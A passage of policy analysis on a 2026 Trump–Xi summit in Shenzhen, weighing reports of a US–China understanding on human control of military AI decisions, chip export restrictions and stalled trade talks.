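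In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries. The understanding Bessent described would go well beyond nuclear weapons, but so far he is the only source for it.

An obvious place for Trump and Xi to put such a promise in writing was the joint declaration they issued with Vladimir Putin the same day. It stated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable for the dialogue, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the main commitments as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and does not include AI among them. Russia's presence might explain this, since an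 understanding between two countries would not belong in a declaration by three.

Bessent probably did not invent the understanding. Trump said he and Xi spent an evening talking about AI, and both have reasons to fear a machine starting a war. But there is no known text, no definition of a major action and no way to check compliance. Checking would be hard anyway, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily tell from outside whether a person or a program chose a target. Reuters also mentions "other safeguards" in the agreement, but Bessent is not reported to have named any.

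### Whether anyone raised the chips or the rule

No official has said publicly that Trump and Xi discussed chips or the remote access rule. Bessent described a "robust discussion" of trade but gave no specifics.

Bessent came closest when he said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy because Trump had taken a "very firm line". If Trump took that line with Xi, Xi must have asked for better chips, or Trump must have expected him to. But Bessent could also have meant Trump's decisions in Washington, since the H200 policy was already almost a year old.

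According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Trump spoke about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, trade and American farmers in his public opening remarks. Lutnick was on the trip, so his Chinese counterparts had a chance to complain to him directly. At least one Chinese official probably did, since the trip came within days of the Commerce Ministry's threat of countermeasures. Whether Xi himself complained is unknown.

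### How the disputes affected the talks

The two governments may have deliberately kept the disputes out of the talks, and most of the public evidence supports this. Xi met Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem." Xi spoke of managing differences, and the readouts contain no protest about the rule.

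Talks between the two governments also continued at the height of the scandal. On 13 November, the day after Huang resigned, they held the first meeting of their Board of Trade, which was set up to arrange tariff cuts. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said American companies needed to stay ahead of them.

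Much of the evidence for this reading is what the governments chose to show, and leaders who appear friendly in public can argue in private. If the two sides did argue about chips, they still met and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

More pessimistically, the disputes may have narrowed what Trump and Xi could agree on. They announced no tariff cuts and no further extension of the truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. The next exchange in the AI dialogue was due around then, but the Chinese readouts mention neither that exchange nor the planned channel for AI incidents. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

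But expectations were already low. American officials had said before the trip that there would be no Board of Trade agreements to announce. The September summit had left the hard questions, including technology restrictions, for the next round, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) also reported that talks on AI and technology-transfer licensing would continue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, so neither had to settle anything in Shenzhen. Nobody has identified an agreement that was ready in October and had disappeared by 19 November, which would be needed to show that the scandal or the rule narrowed the results.

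The third possibility is that Trump used the rule as a bargaining tool. Reuters noted the day the rule came out that he often threatens or takes action on technology before meetings like the one with Xi. The rule would also be easy to soften in a negotiation, because BIS can revise it or grant more licenses.

Otherwise the evidence for this is weak. Reuters described a habit but did not report a plan for this meeting. Washington is not known to have asked for anything in return for softening the rule, nor China to have offered anything. Threats are also usually more useful before they are carried out, but this rule took effect on the day of the meeting. The next day Bessent presented it as a real restriction and did not suggest it was negotiable. Domestic pressure is a better explanation for the timing.

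The first explanation is therefore the most convincing for Shenzhen, though the second may also be partly true. The third could become true later if Trump offers in Miami to loosen the rule in exchange for minerals or soybeans. The rule would then be a bargaining tool, even if it wasn't intended as one.
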